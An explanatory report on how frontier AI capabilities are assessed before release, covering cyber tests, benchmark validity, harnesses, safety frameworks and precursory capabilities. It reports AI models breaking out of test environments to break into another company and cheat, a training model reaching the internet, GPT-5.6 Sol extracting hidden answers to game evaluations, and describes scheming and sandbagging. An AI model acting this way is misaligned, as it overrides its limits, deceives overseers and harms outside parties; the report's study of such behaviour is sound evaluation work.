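# Identifying What a Frontier AI Model Can Change in the World Before It Is Released

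## What has to be identified before release, and by whom

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before a developer releases one, somebody has to work out what the release would make possible, for whom and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the safety-related part of this work a frontier capability assessment, a procedure for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security.

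In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Results from two kinds of tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon became public. The model succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in a cyber test suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI also gave the model a foothold in two simulated computer networks and let it attack. It completed a 32-step intrusion into a mock company in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on a mock industrial control system in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished both. The company result means that someone who already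 has a way into a company network that nobody is actively defending could use this model to carry out the rest of the break-in, with a fair chance of success.

The score is more impressive than the sentence but less useful. Once a model passes nearly every test, the suite can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one, and a bank's head of security can't act on the score. The sentence gives her an actor, a target and a condition to check, which is whether anyone is watching the network. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out what the same intruder could have done without the model, and AISI cautioned that its evidence does not show how models perform against defended company systems. The subject here is how to write such a sentence and how to find out whether it is true.

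### The terms

The word *frontier* has had more than one meaning. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) applied it to models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A few months later, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) applied it to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The government's definition has a practical advantage because it lets people decide to examine a model before they know whether it is dangerous.

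*Capability* means what a model can do, such as complete the 32-step intrusion, when it has suitable tools, instructions and resources. *Propensity* means what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for propensity, such as whether an agent gets around an explicit denial of permission. The two do not always go together. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model may obediently help a criminal, or may break rules while trying to be helpful.

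An *affordance* is something a model gets from its surroundings, such as internet access, tools, money or a user's authority. In a 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 runs, the AI Security Institute gave the models internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models; AISI's cyber suite is one. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A simple harness might let a model type commands into a terminal, show it the output, and save its notes between steps. Without the notes, the same model may lose track of what it was doing halfway through a long job.

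*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In the exercise with seven models, AISI also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber behaviour, since these would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. Evaluators do this because success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, but one that fails may only have had a poor harness or too little time. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) accordingly found that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

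A *threat pathway* is the sequence of steps by which a specified actor could cause a specified harm. A *bottleneck* is the step in that sequence that currently stops most actors. In CSIS's example of propaganda, the model can supply any amount of text, but the propagandist still needs an audience that trusts him.

The *baseline* is what the same actor could achieve without the model, and *uplift* is the difference the model makes. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable virology laboratory protocol, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet, which was the baseline. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model, a large uplift in protocol writing. A separate trial put 153 people in a laboratory with models from mid-2025 and found no significant effect on whether they completed multi-stage work. For those models, at least,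 bench work seems to have been the bottleneck.

A *capability threshold* is a defined level of capability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to the paraphrase in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in the model's November 2026 system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

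### Five questions about one ability

Five questions about a model have to be answered before its release: what it can cause, for good or ill; which cycles of work it shortens; which infrastructure it exposes; which human roles it can fill; and which hidden facts it can reveal. People tend to conflate these questions because a single ability often bears on all five. The ability to find software flaws is a good example of why they should be kept separate.

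A frontier AI model's effects depend on who gets it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a British government team used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which were then repaired. If a criminal group had made the same search earlier, it would have had over 400 possible ways in.

The cycle of work runs from reading the code to installing the repair, and a faster search shortens only the first part. According to the same article, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, an improvement he did not credit to AI. If a model cut the search from a month to an afternoon while repairs still took 50 days, the defender would gain something, but the attacker would gain more because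 he has nothing to repair. CSIS mentions a US research contest in which AI systems found 18 unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches.

How exposed infrastructure is depends on where the flawed software runs and how fast its owners can replace it, and no test of the model can show either. The maker of a phone app can send out a fix overnight, while the operator of a pumping station may have to leave the same flaw in the controller until the next planned shutdown.

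A security researcher finds flaws, judges which ones matter, reports them to the owner, and works only on systems she has permission to touch. AI agents had a poor record of staying within their permissions in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents, in a small number of runs, acted against real people and systems outside their task. A model that can find flaws may still be unfit for a security researcher's job.

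A model can also reveal hidden facts. The 400 flaws were already in public-sector software before the hackathon, which only made them known. Knowledge of the flaws is worth guarding or selling even if its holder never breaks into anything, and the flaws may be a sign of wider problems in the software as a whole.

### Who does the work

Developers do most of the identification before release, each under a safety framework it wrote itself. These published documents state which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and only seven of the twelve stated an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities.

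Governments also test models. The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that in its first year it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, with the computing power used in training as one possible indicator. According to The Indian Express, AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding by May 2026, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive about $10 million for the year. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Both bodies rely on companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that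 AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the American evaluations as voluntary.

Private evaluators are a third group. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* describes METR as a nonprofit that tests frontier models for autonomous capabilities, such as copying themselves onto a new server. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

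These arrangements are about three years old. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first pilot came that September. In October the UK government published *Emerging Processes*, a list of nine voluntary practices. One was to set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Sixteen companies promised policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's scheme to two levels, High and Critical. The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 also deal with thresholds for dangerous capabilities,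 and in May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate public framework to show how its practices fit the two. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Why release is too late a deadline

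Release may be too late a deadline for identifying what a model can do, even though outsiders cannot use the model until then. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaked, was stolen or did damage in internal use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly lists internal misuse, theft and harmful action by autonomous systems.

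Cases from 2026, several of them at OpenAI, show that a model can cause safety failures without being released. OpenAI had let staff use a model built for long, open-ended tasks, and by monitoring that use it found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) both describe the pause that followed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. On 20 September a model still in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

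In October, AISI concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. The fullest description of a changed procedure is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, where the model trains in sealed environments without live internet access; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is the only source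 for this account of its own practices and proposals, and the four evaluators had not yet reported when it announced its agreements with them.

The earlier dates also change what identification involves. During training the model has no customers, so any harm would come through a thief, an employee or the model itself. When staff begin to use the model, they may connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack and code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI treats internal use as a step up in risk for this reason. These connections give the model new affordances even if its capabilities have not changed. Findings about a half-trained model also go out of date quickly, because training continues.

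Testing is now one of the risky stages too. The AI Security Institute reports that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own agents went beyond their task. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. But an evaluator who restricts internet access to keep a test safe also removes something a real attacker would have, and may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

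## Why benchmark names and launch claims do not identify a capability

Several assumptions must hold before a developer's reported score of 96% on a coding benchmark shows that a new model can do nearly everything a programmer does. The tasks must be free of errors, and the model must not have been trained on the answers. The score must reflect the model rather than the software around it or the rules for marking. The tasks must be a fair sample of programming, and real programming must resemble the test closely enough for success to carry over. A model can still score 96% when any of these assumptions is false.

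*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts as reviewers. The review separated each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A high score is direct evidence only about the word problems, so a conclusion about reasoning needs a further argument.

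That argument is often weak. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. In 12.3% of cases, the designers chose all their tasks by convenience sampling, which means taking them from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

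Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Two models that score three points apart may therefore be equally good, and readers of most of the articles had no way to tell.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure it separately from unrelated skills such as producing a required output format, and choose tasks that represent the whole of it. If they reuse an older dataset, they should report its weaknesses. They should also check whether models have already seen the tasks, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without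 peer review, which are common in launch announcements. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench shows how hard it is to keep even a careful benchmark sound. Each task gives a model a codebase and a description of a problem in it, and automated tests check the model's fix. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed tasks, because flaws in the original could lead to misjudging a model's risk. Developers soon quoted scores on it in most major launches.

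OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support for the repaired version eighteen months later. The tasks came from public code that AI developers also use for training, so models could have been trained on the solutions. Many tests were also faulty, and some rejected repairs that worked. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

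That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. To reach 96%, it would have to pass at least 62 of the faulty ones, and prior sight of the solutions would be one obvious explanation. (OpenAI picked the 138 because a model had trouble with them, so the fault rate among the other 362 is probably different.)

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also moved to it, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's 731 public tasks in several programming languages as a clearer signal. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and warns that faulty evaluations can distort decisions about safety and deployment. OpenAI has an interest in how people measure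 its models, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Leaked solutions raise a benchmark score, and overly strict tests lower it. The two errors may not cancel out, and readers cannot tell from the published percentage which is larger.

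### One model, several scores

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, the score depends on both the model and the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by experimentation, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results for GPT-6 Astra, both published on the day it launched in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

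The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, producing twelve scores for one model on one benchmark, from 17.5% to 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness (96.7%) than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

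OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

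The Standard harness still lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms. Much of the launch coverage instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures came from different harnesses and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the improvement was large either way.

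The adapter result matters more for identifying what a release makes possible, because OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products, and a customer or an attacker can have them too. But the 99.9% result comes from puzzle games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says these games lack the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

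The rules for marking can move a result as far as a harness can. METR reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is a length of task measured by how long a human expert needs for it. At the 50% time horizon, METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, over a hundred of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. A curve of this kind has the form

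p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose work resembled the tasks that GPT-5 always failed would not have benefited from its success on the others.

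In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

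| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

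Counting the attempts as failures is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the task as set. But when a model extracts an answer from a restricted environment, METR's standard method scores the attempt as zero, even though the model has shown a skill that a security team would want to know about.

Time horizons are not always this fragile. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and found that the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). A more persistent objection is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while METR says that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that this selection makes extrapolations from METR's chart far too optimistic. He cites OpenAI's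 internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict. These data come from actual work, but they cover only one company over a few months.

### When nearly every answer is right

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The first score was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch issued after finding errors across the benchmark, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain.

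A saturated test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can measure this loss. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. In a common version, the information a question yields about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly yields about thirteen times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of answering correctly.

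Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied the method to tests of biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. They found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a harder group still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risk. A saturated benchmark can therefore still be useful, because an evaluator who looks at individual tasks can see progress that the overall percentage hides.

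A rapid rise in a score also has some value as a warning. Anyone who had judged in 2025 that models could not do hard mathematics had reason to test again well before the score reached 97.6%. The final score cannot show how much further the model's ability extends, or which unsolved problems a mathematician could now settle with it.

### Names wider than their tests

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, and the US government's CAISSI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The reported results, however, are for how accurately the models answered the questions. Accuracy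 was generally about 50% across roughly 30 models, and the best models reached about 67%.

Accuracy on 600 questions does not measure uplift, which is the difference between what a novice achieves with the model and without it. The 67% accuracy could overstate uplift, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or be able to find it in a textbook. It could also understate uplift, because a novice can ask follow-up questions and check doubtful replies elsewhere.

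Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices solve biology problems, some using language models and others using only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's score was therefore a poor guide to what its users achieved, even though the problems were solved at a computer and required no laboratory work.

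Practical work would widen the gap further. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that chemistry benchmarks mainly test question answering, while research requires a chemist to use specialised tools and interpret the results. In its benchmark of 1,078 tasks, which includes simulated laboratory work, models struggled to use chemical software reliably.

DualChem does provide good evidence on the narrower subject of propensity and safeguards, for which models' answers are the right thing to measure. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

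OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published research on medicines. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit overall. It earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. Choosing which compounds to make next is a large part of a medicinal chemist's job. OpenAI states that the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions, and that the models may have already seen the source papers.

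Sometimes a system passes a test of the right capability and still fails in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 such cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software. One was a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases and raised false alarms for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered the cases to illustrate the problem, so they cannot show how common it is.

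Benchmarks are still useful because they are easy to repeat. Scale could test about 30 models on the same 600 questions. To measure uplift for each model, it would have needed a new group of novices each time, and Zhang and colleagues gave their participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Evaluators can use benchmarks to compare models under the same conditions, notice sudden jumps in scores and decide when to run slower, more realistic tests. Open-world evaluations, which set models long tasks in real surroundings, take too many resources to run on every version. But a benchmark score alone cannot support a claim that a particular person could use the model to achieve a particular result.

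### Two launch phrases

Developers often call a model "PhD-level". The phrase may describe the questions in a test, the people who checked them or the quality of the model's answers, and one doesn't imply the others. For example, PhD-level evaluators reviewed DualChem's questions, but a typical model got half of them wrong. The phrase also doesn't specify a field. A doctorate in chemistry doesn't qualify someone to judge a contract, and a model's ability can vary as much between subjects.

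The phrase "PhD-level" also doesn't specify which part of a researcher's work the model can do. People with doctorates answer hard questions, but they also decide which questions deserve a year of work and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could still truthfully call the same models PhD-level based on an exam. The phrase also doesn't indicate how often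 the model is wrong, whether it needs an expert to catch its mistakes, or how well a person without a doctorate would have done with a search engine.

Calling a model "state of the art in cybersecurity" means that it did better than the others in some comparison, which can be true even if it fails most of the time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "state-of-the-art" in a variety of fields. The programmer Simon Willison lists some of the security scores from that launch. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. "State of the art" covers both of Astra's results, but a company deciding how worried to be would draw very different conclusions from each.

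A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Astra scored 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but it had up to four attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 70%. Someone studying a program on his own computer may be able to retry without consequence, while an intruder in a company network may be caught on the first attempt.

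The phrase also does not specify the kind of security work, and finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it are separate jobs. It omits whether anyone was defending the target, what access the attacker started with and whether the version on sale would refuse the request, and it gives no baseline. Because it only states a rank, it becomes false when a rival publishes a higher score, even though the model's abilities have not changed.

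## Drawing up the list of capabilities to examine

To decide which abilities to test for, evaluators can start from harms that people already fear and ask which abilities would make those harms more likely. They can also give the model varied tasks and see what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes both approaches and recommends combining them.

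### Starting from known harms

An analyst who starts from harm picks a disaster, such as a cyber attack that crashes the financial markets, and works out how a model could help someone cause it. The analyst may use forecasting studies, expert surveys, tabletop exercises or the history of similar technologies. The aim is to narrow a broad fear to a particular outcome and kind of person. "AI and chemical weapons" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can test whether a model can help people of low or moderate skill make a known chemical weapon.

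Large developers mostly agree on which domains to examine. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member company's safety framework covers at least two of these three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as rapid self-improvement. The Forum considers such frameworks most useful for risks where the model adds danger beyond what a search engine would, the harm could be very large (for example, tens of billions of dollars in damage), the route to that harm is credible even if unlikely, and the damage could be immediate or irreversible.

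The EU's list is longer. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) explains that developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. This search must cover the model's propensities, such as making things up, and its affordances, such as how closely people supervise it. For each risk, the developer writes a scenario of how the harm could happen in real conditions.

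The duty to look further is useful because a fixed list contains only what its drafters thought of. But outsiders can rarely check how hard a company looked. The Code is voluntary, and signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower filter. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Tracking means testing for the capability at each covered release and preparing safeguards. One candidate is the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

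*Plausible* means that someone can trace a causal path from the model to a severe harm. Here, an attacker could use the model to find a flaw in software that many power companies share, then shut down all of those companies before anyone fixes the flaw. The ability is *measurable* because evaluators can set the model to work on protected software and count the flaws it finds and exploits. *Severe* harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A long national blackout might cause that much harm, though an attack on one company would fall far short of it.

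*Net new* means that nobody could achieve the outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. This is the hardest criterion for the candidate to meet, since skilled government hackers could already find unknown flaws in 2021. It passes because OpenAI counts the scale, the actor and the cost as part of the outcome, and a small gang that could do the same work cheaply against hundreds of targets would be new. *Instantaneous or irremediable* means that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right. People would feel a blackout at once. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had this ability.

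A model that could gradually change the political views of millions of people would meet most of OpenAI's criteria. There is a plausible path to severe harm, researchers can measure persuasion, and the scale and low cost would be new. But the harm would build up over years, and OpenAI requires it to be instantaneous or irremediable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this requirement was the only technical reason he could find for leaving persuasion out. He accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong on the list, but objects that persuasion may not be such a harm, because the people who would have to reverse it may have been persuaded not to. If he is right, persuasion meets the requirement, and OpenAI has misapplied its own rule.

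The criteria also leave out harm that affects many people but costs each of them little. If a model helped swindlers take $200 from each of ten million people, the damage would be $2 billion, a small fraction of what OpenAI calls severe. OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe harms, but an evaluator who worked only from the tracked categories would have no reason to test for this kind of fraud.

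The measurability criterion excludes some dangers because nobody yet knows how to test for them. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, partly for this reason. It includes long-range autonomy and *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently on a test than in real use.

| Risk | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Shared domain | Always assessed | Tracked |
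| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Shared domain | Always assessed | Research |
| Cyber attacks | Shared domain | Always assessed | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Shared domain, as autonomous behaviour | Always assessed | Self-improvement tracked, other forms in research |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Always assessed | Not listed |

A company could therefore follow its own framework fully and never test for manipulation, although the Code would require it to assess manipulation. OpenAI's column may change with the rewrite of its framework.

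### Working back to smaller abilities

Some of the harms on these lists may be well beyond what a model can do, and a test for the complete ability would then give no warning until it was too late. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the evaluator Apollo Research, propose looking for *precursory capabilities*, which are smaller abilities that a model must have before it can have the larger one. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that lead to an accident. In their analogy, a thief robbing a vault needs to know about locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires being able to hold them.

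The main example is *scheming*, which means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. At the mild end of the scale, a model can reason about itself and about the fact that people can affect it. It needs this ability before it can work out that it has to evade its overseers. Further along, it can reason that its goals differ from its overseers' goals, and then that it is less likely to achieve its own if they find out. After that it can lie about its goals or abilities, and later it can do so under strong oversight.

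If one ability is a precursor to a larger one, a model that lacks the precursor also lacks the larger ability. An evaluator can therefore start with the simple abilities and move on to harder tests as the model passes. A model that passes every precursor test may still lack the larger ability, because it may be unable to combine the precursors. *Precursory Capabilities* (Pistillo and Stix, Apollo Research, 2025) suggests using precursors as tripwires, so that a company adds safeguards in smaller steps. Pistillo and Stix also want developers to report each precursor to a government institute when they first find it, without waiting for release.

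It is hard to show that a smaller ability is a necessary precursor to a dangerous one, because a model may reach the dangerous result by a route that nobody charted. Developers have also broken down the same ability differently. For autonomy, Pistillo and Stix found eight precursors in Anthropic's documents, seven in OpenAI's and two in Google DeepMind's. They present their own scale for scheming only as an illustration, and suggest that a fuller version would be a network of abilities. It is also hard to establish that a model lacks a precursor, since it may fail a test because of a poor harness.

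### Letting the model show what it can do

The simplest way to start from the model is open-ended red teaming, where people try whatever they think of. Users have found odd failures by similar trial and error, such as models that could not count the letter *r* in "strawberry". Specialists can follow up anything that looks strange, but they are expensive, and each tends to try what they already know.

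In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model, the "scientist", to probe another, the "subject". The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is interestingly new. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Tasks it consistently solves are recorded as capabilities, and tasks it consistently fails are recorded as failures. The loop then repeats.

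Lu and colleagues ran it 5,000 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. The runs produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from puzzles to legal texts, at about $0.10 per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online, but it failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row.

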